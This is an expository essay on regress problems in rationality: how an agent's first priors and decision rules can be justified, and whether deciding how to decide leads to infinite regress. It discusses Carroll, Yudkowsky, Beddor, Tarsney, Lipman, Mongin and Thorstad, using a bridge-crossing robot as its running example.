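The bridge robot's prior is 0.2 because its designer typed in that number. That explains where the prior came from, but not whether it was a good choice. If the designer had accidentally typed 0.02 instead, we could explain the robot's prior in the same way. And if the bridge turned out to close only one day in fifty, the typo would have given the robot a better prior than the designer intended.

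The designer can defend the robot's prior of 0.2 with last year's closure records, but those records justify it only to someone who expects this year to be similar. Justifying the robot's prior therefore requires justifying the designer's. This is true of every method for choosing priors, because each starts with a judgment by the designer, such as which expert to ask or how to list the possibilities.

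The causal explanation for a prior can still affect whether it seems justified. Anyone who learns that the 0.2 came from a random number generator has a reason to distrust it. But that reason depends on the belief that random numbers rarely make good priors, and someone can ask what justifies that belief too.

### Carroll's Tortoise

Perhaps the designer could store a justification in the robot along with its rules. Lewis Carroll, the author of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, showed what goes wrong with a plan of this kind. Carroll (1895), in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, has Achilles try to make the Tortoise accept a simple piece of geometry:

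- A: Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: Those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B, but not that Z must be true if they are. Achilles asks it to accept this as a further statement, C. The Tortoise agrees, has him write C in his notebook, and still doesn't accept Z. Achilles protests that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. This goes into the notebook as D, and the next such statement goes in as E. Months later the notebook holds a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise still hasn't accepted Z.

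Achilles keeps adding premises, but the Tortoise fails to draw a conclusion from them, so each new premise only makes the list longer.

The same thing can happen in a robot. Suppose its memory contains "short route: 8", "long route: 7" and the sentence "take the route with the higher expected utility". If no part of the program compares the two numbers and drives the robot along the route with the higher one, the robot stays where it is. Adding "obey the previous sentence" to its memory doesn't help, because no part of the program acts on that sentence either.

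In *Created Already in Motion*, an essay on Read the Sequences, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky concludes from Carroll's dialogue that a mind must be "created already in motion". He uses the word "dynamic" for something a system does, as opposed to data it stores. In his example, a mind believes that pulling a toddler off the train tracks is "fuzzle", and that there is a toddler on the tracks. It does nothing unless it also has a dynamic that sends whatever it labels "fuzzle" to its muscles or motors. Even if it proved that minds with this dynamic are more fuzzle than minds without it, it would not change unless it already had another dynamic that replaces its own program with one it believes to be more fuzzle.

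Philosophers now discuss the issue as the Adoption Problem, which Saul Kripke raised in 1974. Cohnitz and Nicolai (2021) state it as the claim that nobody can adopt a new logical rule without already being able to infer with it, in which case adopting it is unnecessary. They argue that many revisions of logic avoid the problem. *Kripke, Quine, the ‘Adoption Problem’ and the Empirical Conception of Logic* (2024) criticizes Kripke's original version but defends a similar one for a significant class of basic principles. A designer can avoid the problem by installing the rule from outside. A robot that can edit its own program can install the rule itself, but only because it already has a working rule for editing.

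Every agent that reasons uses some rule that nobody argued it into using. That rule may be terrible. For example, a robot could be programmed to choose whichever of two actions has the lower expected utility, and it would still act.

### Using a mind to examine itself

An agent that can't start from nothing may still be able to use the rules it has to check those same rules. Yudkowsky defends this approach in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (Read the Sequences). For example, to decide whether to trust Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest theory that fits the facts, he looks at how well it has worked and whether the universe seems to be the kind of place where it would work. He does this with his present brain and methods, since he has no others. If a principle does badly, he changes it and re-examines everything with the improved set.

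Yudkowsky argues in Read the Sequences' *No Universally Compelling Arguments* that a neutral judge with no assumptions could not examine the principles from outside, because removing every assumption from a mind would leave something like a rock, which no argument can persuade.

Yudkowsky thinks this apparent circularity is acceptable, and he uses a comparison to explain why. Suppose a sheet of paper carries two statements, that everything on the sheet is true and that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. The first statement supports the second, but nothing connects the sheet to any helium atom, so the stated mass could be right only by coincidence. A person who trusts past experience, by contrast, can explain how evolution and the senses caused brains to match the world. That explanation relies on the methods it supports, but it describes a process that could have made them accurate.

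### Agents that expect the opposite

A very bad reasoner may judge its own reasoning to be sound. In Yudkowsky's example, two agents watch someone draw four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. Both follow Bayes' theorem, but one gives the next ball a 5/7 probability of being red and the other gives it 2/7. The first began by treating every proportion of red balls as equally likely. The second could have been certain that the barrel held six red and six white balls and that nobody would put any back, so two red and five white would remain.

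Suppose the second agent reasons this way about everything, so that the more often something has happened, the less it expects it to happen again. If its forecasts have failed four times and succeeded once, it gives the next one a 5/7 probability of success, because it treats forecasts like balls drawn from a barrel that started with six successes and six failures. An ordinary learner would give it 2/7. Yudkowsky imagines asking such agents why they keep using priors that have never worked, and hearing them give those failures as the reason.

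More ordinary agents also endorse themselves. Under the squared penalty that the designer used to question the site manager, a robot with a prior of 0.2 expects a penalty of 0.16 for itself and 0.20 for a robot with a prior of 0.4. The robot with a prior of 0.4 expects 0.24 for itself and 0.28 for the other. Each therefore expects its own prior to be more accurate. The same holds for an agent with any coherent prior under any scoring rule of this kind, which philosophers call strictly proper. An agent that chooses a prior only by its expected accuracy will therefore always choose the one it has.

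Yudkowsky replies that human minds aren't a random sample of possible minds, because natural selection would quickly have eliminated brains that expected the opposite of what experience suggests. This explains why we don't meet such people, and it gives those of us who already learn from experience a consistent account of why we can.

The appeal to natural selection won't persuade the agent with the barrel, which would take a long history of selection against its kind as evidence that its kind was about to do better. Nor will it help somebody who doubts that the past is any guide to the future, because all the evidence for natural selection comes from the past. Yudkowsky concedes much of this. He doesn't expect a justification that starts from scratch, and says that his own is a "reflective loop". He trusts common sense to distinguish this from a vicious circle, but common sense is among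 the things being examined, so a sufficiently odd mind might draw the distinction differently.

The reply is even weaker for a designed agent, because no selection process removed robots with bad priors before this one was built. The only defense of its prior is that somebody competent chose it, and that defense again depends on the designer.

### What could make a prior right?

Subjective Bayesians stop the regress of justification early, because they accept any coherent prior without asking for a further reason. Beddor (2026), in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, tests this view with an agent called irrational Ira, who starts out certain that the moon is made of green cheese and that goblins control all puppies. Ira's probabilities are coherent, and as long as the evidence is logically consistent with these beliefs, conditionalization requires him to stay certain of them. Beddor thinks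 it plainly wrong to call Ira rational.

A subjectivist can reply that Ira is mistaken but not irrational. That may be enough for a designer, who can use their own probabilities to predict that a robot like Ira would do badly. But this amounts to advising designers to build in their own beliefs, and if Ira is the designer, he will build a robot that shares his mistake.

Objective Bayesians want constraints that would rule out probabilities like Ira's. Beddor argues that the usual ones are either too weak or too strong. Ira can satisfy Regularity, which allows a probability of 1 only for necessary truths, just by lowering his confidence in the cheese to 0.99. The Principal Principle, which roughly requires a person's probability for an event to match their estimate of its objective chance, doesn't help much either.

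The principle of indifference errs in the opposite direction, because it can keep an agent from learning. Suppose a robot assigns the same probability to each of the 1,048,576 possible sequences of open and closed days over 20 days. It then finds the bridge open for 19 days in a row. Two sequences remain, one ending with an open day and one with a closed day, so its probability that the bridge will be open tomorrow is still 1/2, as it was at the start. If the robot had instead spread its probability evenly over the possible rates of closure, the figure would be 20/21. That prior lets the robot learn, but the principle of indifference gives no reason to choose it over the first. Beddor sees a similar problem with skeptical hypotheses. Before any evidence comes in, an even-handed agent has no reason to favor the view that the world is roughly as it appears over the view that a demon is deceiving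 it.

He also complains that objectivists tend to produce a list of constraints without explaining why those belong on it.

### Beddor's externalism about priors

Externalists allow that an agent's starting point can be right even if the agent cannot justify it. The best-known externalist theory of belief is reliabilism, according to which a belief is justified if it tends to be true across relevantly similar situations. Whether it does depends on the world, and the believer need not be able to prove it.

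Beddor extends this to first priors. A probability isn't true or false, but it can be close to the truth or far from it, so he replaces truth with accuracy. With the squared penalty, accuracy is 1 minus the penalty. The reliability of a prior is its average accuracy over the relevantly similar situations. Suppose these are five mornings, on one of which the bridge is closed:

| Prior probability of closure | Accuracy if closed | Accuracy if open | Reliability over five mornings |
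|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.35 |

A prior is justified only if it is reliable enough. Beddor suggests setting the threshold at the highest score the agent can reach on the topic, so an agent with modest abilities can have a justified prior that isn't the best possible one. Ira's prior falls far short, since the moon isn't made of cheese in any situation much like ours. The barrel agent's prior also falls short if the agent lives in a world where patterns tend to continue.

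The best score in the table goes to 0.2, which is exactly the fraction of similar mornings on which the bridge is closed. Beddor proves that this holds in general. Averaging over a finite set of situations is the same as calculating an expectation with a prior that gives each situation equal probability. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, every coherent prior has the best score by its own expectations, so this equal prior has the best average score. The result that supported every prior now supports only one, because the set of similar situations determines which prior's expectations to use.

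The choice of winner also changes the advice about how to update on evidence. Suppose the agent will receive exactly one of the possible messages and will be certain which. Among rules that respond only to the message, the most reliable is to conditionalize the equal prior on it. An agent with that prior should therefore conditionalize in the ordinary way. The agent with the barrel would be more reliable if it updated as though it had the equal prior, but by its own calculations that would be a mistake. Beddor accepts that what an agent should do by its own calculations can differ from what is reliable, and thinks justification involves both.

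The old objections to reliabilism apply here too. Two people could have the same trusting priors, one in an ordinary world and the other in a world where a demon makes all appearances misleading. The second person's priors are unreliable, but many philosophers find it harsh to call those priors unjustified. A friendly demon could also rearrange the world to make Ira's priors accurate. Beddor mentions several replies without choosing between them. One is to count only situations that are normal for the agent's faculties, which excludes both demons.

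This choice has practical consequences for a designed agent. Suppose the owner moves the bridge robot to a port where the bridge is raised three days in five. If the relevant situations are the nearby ones, the robot's probability of 0.2 is no longer justified, although nothing inside the robot has changed. If the relevant situations are the ones the designer built it for, 0.2 is still justified, even though the robot keeps driving to a bridge it usually can't cross.

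The theory depends heavily on which situations count as similar. In a footnote, Beddor describes a version that gives more weight to situations that are closer or more normal. The ideal prior in that version equals the weights, so justifying the prior requires justifying the weights. Beddor can answer that facts about closeness or normality fix the weights, whatever anyone believes. That would stop the regress of justification at a fact about the world, but the designer would still need a prior to estimate that fact.

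### Doubt about the decision rule

An agent may also be uncertain about its decision rule. Suppose the bridge robot assigns a probability of 0.5 to the claim that it should maximize expected utility, and 0.5 to the claim that it should follow a more cautious rule, which averages an act's expected utility with its worst result. The long route is worth 7 by both rules. The short route is worth 8 by expected utility, but only (8 + 0) / 2 = 4 by the cautious rule. The two rules rank the routes differently, so the robot needs a second-order rule for choosing when it is unsure which first-order rule to follow. If it is also unsure of the second-order rule, it needs a third-order rule, and so on.

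This problem would arise even for an agent that could do any calculation instantly and without using any resources, because it could still be unsure which rule is right.

Sometimes the series settles by itself. Let the robot carry its two rules up to the next level and apply them to its own doubt. The short route is now worth either 8 or 4, with equal probability. The expected value is 6, and the cautious rule averages that with the worse figure, 4, to get 5. Repeating the step gives:

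| Level | Short route by expected utility | Short route by the cautious rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 5.25 |
| 4 | 5.375 | 5.3125 |

The gap shrinks to a quarter of its size each time, and both columns approach 5⅓. From the second level on, both figures are below 7, so the robot can take the long route without deciding which rule is right. If the long route were worth exactly 5⅓, the left column would stay above that figure and the right column below it at every level, and the robot would have to work out the limit to find that the routes were tied.

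Tarsney, in *Metanormative Regress*, calls a 2021 proof by Trammell the most promising argument that such series settle. The proof requires that the agent take only finitely many rules seriously at each level, and that each rule give every act a number on a shared scale. The rules must also be "compromising", which means that an act's new value lies strictly between the lowest and highest values from the level below, unless those are equal. The values are then certain to settle, though perhaps only after the series has continued beyond all the finite levels. They are certain to converge along the finite levels 1, 2, 3 and so on if, in addition, small changes in the values at one level produce only small changes at the next and the same rule is right at every level.

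The requirement to compromise matters a great deal. Suppose the robot gives expected utility a probability of 0.99 at every level and gives the remaining 0.01 to a rule that considers only the worst case. The short route's worst-case value is 0 at every level. Its expected-utility value starts at 8 and falls by 1% with each further level, approaching 0. By the fifteenth level it is 6.95 and both rules favor the long route, so a rule with a probability of only 0.01 has changed the robot's choice. If the robot instead divides its confidence between a worst-case rule and a best-case rule, the two values stay at 0 and 10 at every level.

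Tarsney objects that many rules people take seriously break the conditions. One is to act on whichever theory seems most likely to be true, which involves no compromise. He also thinks that an ideal reasoner should give some probability to infinitely many rules, with no limit on the values they assign, and this too can prevent the series from settling. Even where the proof applies, the robot has to be certain that the right rule at each level is a compromising one. This assumes less than certainty about a single rule, but nobody has justified it.

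### Stopping the series with one external norm

Tarsney concludes that at least one norm must apply to agents whether or not they believe it. On the opposing view, internalism, a norm applies to an agent only if she accepts it or accepts a higher norm that deals with her doubts about it. He argues that a reasonable person should be a little unsure about norms at every level, so if internalism were true, nothing she did would be rational, even if she could reason perfectly. He finds that unacceptable and rejects internalism.

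He also has a simpler argument, that a general theory of rationality covers everybody, including people who reject it. The only way to avoid this is to count an act as rational whenever the agent believes it is. But then nobody could be wrong about what is rational, and it is hard to see what beliefs about rationality would be about.

He exempts the enkratic principle from doubt. This norm requires people to act in line with their beliefs about what they have reason to do. To cover uncertainty, he takes it to mean maximizing expected choiceworthiness, where an act's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons that really favor it. An agent following this norm takes account of its doubts about what is valuable, but not of its doubts about what is rational. For example, if the bridge robot is unsure whether late delivery is worth 9 or 5, it uses the average, even if it also doubts that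 it should use averages.

One could stop the series sooner by holding that people should follow the true theory of value, whatever they believe about it. Tarsney's main objection is a case from Podgorski. Someone thinks two moral theories are equally likely to be true. She can choose a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. One theory values the outcomes at 1 and −2, and the other at −2 and 1. On either theory alone, the gamble has an expected value of −0.5, so the safe option is better. But she also knows that the gamble will produce whichever outcome the true theory values at 1. She can be certain that the gamble is better, yet following the true theory would mean turning it down. If she maximizes expected choiceworthiness instead, the gamble has a value of 1 and she takes it.

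The robot that is unsure whether to follow expected utility or the cautious rule takes different routes under Trammell's series and Tarsney's norm. Trammell's series converges to a value of 5⅓ for the short route, so the robot goes the long way round. Tarsney's norm gives no weight to the robot's partial belief in the cautious rule, because that is a belief about rationality. The short route's value therefore stays at 8, and the robot crosses the bridge.

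Tarsney's case for having some external norm is stronger than his case for this one, as he more or less says. He uses expected choiceworthiness as a simple example, and notes that a principle allowing other attitudes to risk would stop the regress equally well. He prefers a norm that prohibits an act only when some alternative is at least as likely to reach any given level of choiceworthiness and more likely to reach some level. He argues that in ordinary circumstances this norm agrees closely with maximizing expected choiceworthiness. But if we consider only the figures for the bridge, it permits either route.

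### Why a hard-wired rule escapes the series

The original bridge robot has none of these problems. Its program multiplies, adds, compares the totals and starts the wheels. It doesn't consult its rule and decide to accept it. As Yudkowsky puts it, "The code is not given to the AI; the code is the AI." The program also stores no probability that maximizing expected utility is the right thing to do, so there is no uncertainty about the rule to carry up to a second level.

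A robot hard-wired to consider only worst cases would also avoid the series, and so would the one that sends the lower number to the wheels. Avoiding the series results from how a machine is built, and machines with incompatible rules can all do it. A hard-wired rule does resemble Tarsney's external norm in one way, since the agent acts on it regardless of what the agent believes. But an external norm is supposed to be correct for the agent, and hard-wiring a rule can't make it correct.

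People sometimes act without doubt in a similar way. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli, whom Tarsney discusses, says he can simply play a chord on a guitar but has to think about how to play it on a banjo. He wouldn't bet his life on what the guitar's strings are, but the doubt doesn't occur to him as he plays. Sepielli grants that this explains how people manage to act without settling the doubt, but doesn't show that they are right to do so.

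For a designed agent, the question is whether its designers' choice of rule is justified. In *The AI-design regress*, Robinson (2025) considers designers of AI systems that make moral decisions affecting other people. People disagree about which decisions such a system should make and which methods would produce them. Robinson argues that designers should avoid arbitrary choices, but that trying to do so leads to a regress much like the one about higher-order rules. Robinson finds existing proposals for where to stop either too arbitrary or too difficult to implement, and offers a new strategy.

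The designer can't avoid hard-wiring a starting point by building a robot that doubts its own rule. For the robot with two rules, somebody still had to hard-wire a probability of 0.5 for each rule and a procedure for carrying the robot's doubt from one level to the next.

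## Does deciding how to decide lead to an infinite regress?

The bridge robot's program doesn't check whether its calculations are worth doing. With two routes this hardly matters, but a robot with ten thousand possible routes and an impatient customer could spend more time finding the best route than it would save by taking it. It would do better to check first whether the calculation is worth the time, but that check is itself a calculation.

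Leonard Savage raised the problem in 1967, in a passage that *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman 1991) quotes at the start. Suppose a person wins $10 if she correctly names the billionth digit of π, and computing it would cost her $20. The digit follows from the definition of π, so the laws of probability require her to be certain of it. To comply fully with the theory, she would have to compute the digit and lose $10 overall. If she guesses, she has a one in ten chance of winning, which is worth $1 on average. Savage asked whether the theory could make allowance for the cost of thinking, "or would that entail paradox?"

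An obvious fix is to list computing the digit as one of her options. If she gives each digit a probability of 1/10, guessing is worth $1 and computing is worth −$10, so she guesses. Computing is the better option only if the prize is above about $22. But her probabilities now break the laws of probability, and she had to do some arithmetic to decide whether to compute the digit.

### Does calculating ever pay?

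The repair also seems to imply that an agent that maximizes expected utility should never calculate expected utilities if calculation uses up anything of value, as Schwarz argues in *Is it ever rational to calculate expected utilities?*

Suppose the bridge robot can cross, go round, or first calculate which route is better and then take it, at a cost of 0.1. If q is the probability that the calculation will favor the short route,

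EU(calculate) = q × 8 + (1 − q) × 7 − 0.1.

This is at most 7.9, and the robot gets 8 by crossing at once. The calculation can only send it down a route it could have taken without losing the 0.1. The argument relies on the assumption that the calculation's result is unrelated to whether the bridge is open. That seems right, since the result depends only on the robot's own numbers.

Schwarz considers the reply that nobody at a fork in the road can simply go left or right. On this view, a person always picks by some process, such as calculating or following instinct, so calculating competes only with other processes. Schwarz doubts this because the person would then need a process for choosing the process, and so on without end, and people don't go through an infinite series of choices at a fork. Schwarz also asks why, if the series can stop at some level, it can't stop one level earlier,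 with the person just going left.

Schwarz also points out that perfect Bayesian agents "never calculate anything, because they already know the result". The result follows from their own probabilities and utilities. An agent with a reason to calculate must be imperfect, and Schwarz thinks it is unclear whether expected utility is the right standard for what such an agent should do.

### Treating an unfinished sum as an unknown fact

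Lipman models imperfect agents of this kind. To represent what such an agent hasn't yet worked out, Lipman uses the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's idea of "impossible possible worlds", states that logic rules out but the agent has not yet ruled out. The person betting on π has ten states, one for each digit, and nine of them are contradictory. In the model, thinking consists of eliminating the contradictory states. Lipman traces the approach to the philosopher Ian Hacking's 1967 reply to Savage.

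This also removes Schwarz's puzzle, in which the robot values the routes at 8 and 7 before it has done the sum. Suppose instead that the robot knows the long route is worth 7 but hasn't yet multiplied out the figures for the short route, and thinks the answer is equally likely to be 8 or 5. The short route then seems to be worth 6.5. Calculating first is worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 7 − 0.1 = 7.4, more than taking either route directly. The result now gives the robot information about the short route's value, so calculating is useful in the same way as a report from the site office.

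The robot still has to decide whether to calculate, and it may be unsure about that too. Economists had faced the same problem. Some explained people's imperfect choices by supposing that finding the best act takes time and effort, so people use the best method within those limits to find a good one. Lipman thought this looked inconsistent, because if the best act is hard to find, the best method may be too.

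In *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, Thorstad (2022) illustrates the resulting series of decision problems with someone saving for retirement. In the first problem, D₀, the options are amounts of money to save. The next problem, D₁, adds methods for deciding how much to save, such as working through a budget or following a rule of thumb. D₂ adds ways of choosing among those methods, and nothing obvious prevents a D₃ or a D₄.

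### Lipman's model

In Lipman's example, an agent chooses between a sure $100 and a payment of $0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent can read the number and knows what a prime is, so its information determines which option is better, but it may not know whether the number is prime.

Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.6 that the number is prime. The bet on the number is then worth 0.4 × 200 = $80, so the $100 looks better. If the agent could test the number for free, it would take the $100 when the number is prime and the $200 when it isn't, for an expected value of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 200 = $140. But the agent thinks the test is equally likely to cost $10 or $90, so testing is worth 140 − 50 = $90 on average, and taking the $100 still looks best.

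Now suppose the agent can look up the cost of the test in a manual, which takes $5 worth of its time. If the test costs $10, the agent runs it and expects $130. If the test costs $90, the agent skips it and takes the $100. Looking up the cost is therefore worth 0.5 × 130 + 0.5 × 100 − 5 = $110, more than any other option. An economist who left the manual out of the model would wrongly predict that the agent takes the $100 at once.

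| Level | Options that first appear here | What the agent may not know |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Take the $100, or take the bet | Whether the number is prime |
| 1 | Test the number, then choose | What the test costs |
| 2 | Look up the cost, then decide whether to test | Whether the manual covers this test |
| 3 | Check the manual's index before reading it | Whether the index is complete |

The general model starts with a set of acts, D₀, and a set of states, S₀, which represents all the agent's uncertainty about those acts. A utility function gives the value each act seems to the agent to have in each state. A computation is a function from states to outputs. For example, a complete test for primes has one output in the state "prime" and another in the state "not prime".

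A decision procedure either consists of a single act or begins with a computation. If it begins with a computation, it specifies an act or a further computation for each possible output, so it can branch many times. Lipman writes D(S) for the set of all procedures that use computations about the states in S, so D₁ = D(S₀).

The new procedures bring new uncertainty, for instance about their costs. Lipman represents it with another set of states, S₁, and extends the utility function to cover the procedures in D₁. He requires that the agent's view of the old options stay the same, because the economist is adding to the model and nothing has happened to the agent. The next set of options is D₂ = D(S₀ × S₁), where S₀ × S₁ contains every combination of a state from S₀ with a state from S₁. In general,

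Dₙ₊₁ = D(S₀ × S₁ × … × Sₙ).

Lipman is looking for a point where the regress stops. He wants a fixed point, which here means a set of options that stays the same when we list everything the agent is unsure of about them and then add every way of reducing that uncertainty. A fixed point is easy to find for an agent that has no uncertainty or can do nothing about it, but Lipman wants one for an agent that is unsure and can think.

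### Why the finite levels are not enough

Suppose we build D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on, and collect every procedure that appears at any finite level. Lipman calls this collection D_ω, where ω is the first infinite ordinal, which comes after all the whole numbers.

D_ω is still incomplete, because it has no option for investigating all the levels together. One such procedure would perform a computation about the uncertainty at level 0, then one about level 1, then one about level 2, and so on forever. Each step appears at some finite level, but the whole procedure doesn't appear at any of them.

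Banning procedures that never stop doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose a computation can output any whole number, and a procedure responds to an output of n by running a computation that first appears at level n. This procedure always stops after two computations, yet no finite level contains all of its possible second steps. Adding this procedure to the list introduces further uncertainty, and the series continues.

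The finite levels are enough under stricter conditions. Lipman's results imply that D_ω is a fixed point if each computation has finitely many possible outputs and draws on fewer levels than some fixed finite number, and if the number of computations an agent can perform has a finite bound. A robot with a deadline and limited memory plausibly meets these conditions. Lipman didn't want to rely on them, because in many problems the time available has no obvious maximum and the agent could always do one more computation.

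### Continuing past infinity

Lipman therefore continues the series through ω + 1, ω + 2 and beyond, much as Trammell (2021) does for doubts about decision rules. At most positions he adds new procedures and new uncertainty. At a limit ordinal, a position such as ω with no immediate predecessor, he collects everything from the earlier positions.

To show that this series settles, Lipman compares the size of a procedure, measured by its number of histories, with the cofinality of a limit ordinal. A history is a record of the computations performed so far and their outputs. The cofinality of a limit ordinal is the length of the shortest sequence of smaller ordinals that eventually passes every ordinal below the limit. The cofinality of ω, the first infinite ordinal, is ω, because no finite list of whole numbers passes every whole number, but the infinite list 1, 2, 3, … eventually passes each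 one.

Lipman proves that the options at a limit ordinal α form a fixed point if the cofinality of α is greater than both

- the number of histories in any procedure, and
- the limit on how many levels one computation can draw on.

He also shows that the number of histories is bounded. If each computation has k possible outputs, there is one history of length 0, at most k of length 1, at most k² of length 2, and so on, so the total is at most 1 + k + k² + k³ + …. For any given size, some ordinal has a larger cofinality, so some ordinal always meets the condition, and the series must settle by that ordinal.

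Suppose, for example, that every output is 0 or 1 and each computation draws on finitely many levels. A procedure then has at most countably many histories (we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on), so it draws on at most countably many levels. Any countable set of ordinals below the first uncountable ordinal has an upper bound that is also below it. So all of a procedure's computations have appeared by some earlier level, and the procedure was already on the list.

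### The limit on a single computation

The proof depends on limiting what one computation can reveal. Without such a limit, every set of states could have a computation that outputs "yes" if the true state is in the set and "no" otherwise. Georg Cantor proved that any collection, even an infinite one, has more subsets than members. Three states, for example, form eight sets, counting the empty one. There would therefore be more computations than states, and at least as many procedures as computations. Lipman argues that the states could not then represent all the agent's possible uncertainty about its procedures, so no fixed point would exist.

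Lipman's remedy is to fix a number in advance and require every computation to draw on fewer levels than that. A computation draws on a level if changing only that level's part of the state could change the output. The test for primes, for example, draws on level 0 alone. The fixed number may be a very large infinite one, so Lipman thinks the requirement excludes little that anybody would want to include.

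### What the theorem establishes

Lipman stresses that "the modeller, not the agent" goes through this series, in order to describe all the agent's options and how they appear to it. Given a complete description, he assumes that the agent takes the option that seems best to it. The agent may be badly mistaken about which option is best, but Lipman thinks that if it took one it didn't see as best, we could only put this down to whim and could not hope to predict it. On this account, an agent's rationality is limited only in how it sees its options, and choosing among them takes no further work.

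This answers the charge of inconsistency, but the theorem shows only that the list of options stops growing. A complete list may still have no best option. Suppose that thinking for n hours has a net value of 100 − 100/2ⁿ. One hour is worth 50, two hours 75 and three hours 87.5. However long the agent thinks, thinking for one hour longer would be better, so no amount of thinking is best.

The agent also can't settle everything by thinking, because no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself. The agent can look up the cost of the test, but it would need another procedure to learn in advance what the lookup will cost.

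Lipman leaves open where the agent's first impressions come from, calling the formation of priors "an important and difficult problem". An agent that hasn't worked out what its information implies may respond differently when the same problem is laid out differently. He imagines someone with a list of 45,000 strategies, where the second is better than the first in every circumstance. She will probably notice and avoid the first. If the better strategy is 20,000th on the list instead, she is more likely to miss it. A model of her choices therefore has to start with how the problem looks to her before she thinks about it, and neither the facts of the problem nor Lipman's theorem supplies that.

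### A series that doesn't settle

Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, reaches a much less favorable conclusion about optimization, but doesn't object to infinite series as such. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle had argued in 1949 that the theory that every intelligent act needs an intelligent act of planning before it is absurd, because the planning would also need planning, in an infinite regress. Mongin replies with the example of common knowledge from game theory. Two players have common knowledge of the rules if each knows them, each knows that the other knows them, and so on forever. Game theorists can define common knowledge without mentioning infinity, and nobody has to go through the levels. Mongin therefore asks whether a series converges, which in the simplest case means that the recommendation stays the same from some level on.

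He adapts a model that he published with Walliser in 1988. A firm has to decide how much to produce at each possible wage, and it employs programmers to work this out. Suppose there are two wages and two levels of output, with these profits before programming costs:

| | Make 100 units | Make 60 units |
|---|---|---|
| Low wage | $500 | $400 |
| High wage | $150 | $200 |

Ignoring programming costs, the best rule is a flexible one that makes 100 units at the low wage and 60 at the high wage. But the programmers earn the same wage as everybody else, and a rule with more distinct outputs takes more programming. Suppose each distinct output costs $10 to program at the low wage and $20 at the high wage. At the low wage, the flexible rule earns 500 − 20 = $480, while "always make 100" earns 500 − 10 = $490. At the high wage, the flexible rule earns $160, while "always make 60" earns $180. The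 firm should therefore replace the flexible rule with a second-level rule, "adopt 'always make 100' at the low wage and 'always make 60' at the high wage".

The second-level rule also has two distinct outputs, and the firm hasn't yet counted the cost of programming it. When it does, it finds that a constant rule would again be cheaper at each wage, so it needs a third-level rule to pick the right constant one. The same thing happens at every level, because the firm counts the cost of each rule only at the next level. Mongin shows that if more varied rules always cost more, the series settles only if the original rule was constant, which would mean making the same amount whatever the wage.

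In this example, the firm makes 100 units at the low wage and 60 at the high wage at every level, and only the rule behind the output keeps changing. That seems fairly harmless. It would be worse if "always make 100" cost $150 more to program than "always make 60", because the firm would then switch to 60 units at the low wage too. Mongin also says the regress would have a completely different character if the wage didn't affect the costs at every level.

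In Lipman's series, each level keeps all the earlier options and adds more, and he proves that the list is eventually complete. Mongin instead asks whether the best rule stays best when the next level includes a cost that the previous one left out. A defender of optimization could avoid Mongin's problem with a model like Lipman's final one, in which every option already includes its full cost. But Lipman's proof shows only that such a model exists, so the defender would first have to find it.

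Mongin also considers the reply that people can reason only up to some finite level, but he answers that this moves the problem from the agent to the economist. If people optimize up to the fifth level and stop, they may not really be optimizing. If they unknowingly keep optimizing at higher levels, the economist has to specify the costs at those levels, and the regress starts again. By contrast, a firm that optimizes up to the fifth level and then sticks with the result has a method that settles at once, though it may be very inefficient. Mongin calls his conclusion an argument rather than an impossibility theorem, and thinks it works only if the burden of proof falls on those who defend optimization.

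### Judging acts and deliberation separately

Philosophers have asked what exactly the regress problem is. The full title of Smith (1991), *Deciding How to Decide*, raises the question of whether there is one at all. *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (Lin, 2014) takes the task to be explaining what makes it rational to stop, since people in daily life do stop at some finite level. Correctly predicting where people stop would not be enough, because the explanation has to give a reason for stopping.

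Thorstad thinks that solutions like Lipman's are too far from the problems that people face. The effort of solving a decision problem rises quickly with its level in the series, while the benefit of going up another level soon shrinks. He doubts that the levels beyond the finite ones have much to do with someone deciding how much to save. Lipman can reply that the saver doesn't have to solve the problems in the series. Thorstad accepts that the series describes the problem a person faces, and that she needn't think of it that way herself. But Lipman's final model includes how each option seems to the agent, and the options can include procedures that run forever. A person probably has no view of most of these.

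Thorstad's other objection concerns the idea that an act is rational if it results from a rational way of deciding. On this view, if the best option in Lipman's final model leads someone to an act, the act is rational. Thorstad tests the idea with a familiar puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much is the ball? Many intelligent people answer 10 cents, though the right answer is 5. Double-checking every quick answer would be expensive, so it can be sensible to let some go unchecked, even though a few will be wrong. If the answer inherited its status from that sensible policy, we would have to call it rational. Thorstad thinks we should say instead that the person managed her thinking well but reasoned and answered badly. (Lipman wants to predict choices and doesn't need to call them rational, so this objection applies only to people who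 use his theorem as a standard of rationality.)

Some writers try to stop the regress by lowering the standard for a decision. The philosopher Jon Elster proposed that at some level people should stop deliberating and satisfice, meaning settle for an option that is good enough. Thorstad answers that a satisficer must still choose what counts as good enough and in what order to look at the options, and can deliberate about both.

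Thorstad's own solution, level separation, is to judge acts and ways of deliberating directly, each by its own expected utility. An act is rational if no available act has higher expected utility. A way of deliberating is rational if no available way of deliberating has higher expected utility, taking into account the time and effort it requires. In his example, someone booking a hotel for a conference takes the first room that costs less than $150, is within five miles, has at least three stars and offers breakfast. This is a sensible way to choose a room, but it leads her to pass up an excellent $100 room six miles away and take a barely satisfactory one near the top of her price range. Thorstad concludes that she deliberated rationally but booked irrationally.

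The same treatment works for Savage's bet. Only the true digit is the right bet, as the theory says. But with a $10 prize, computing the digit is a worse way of deciding than guessing. The person is therefore right to guess, even though she will bet on the wrong digit nine times out of ten.

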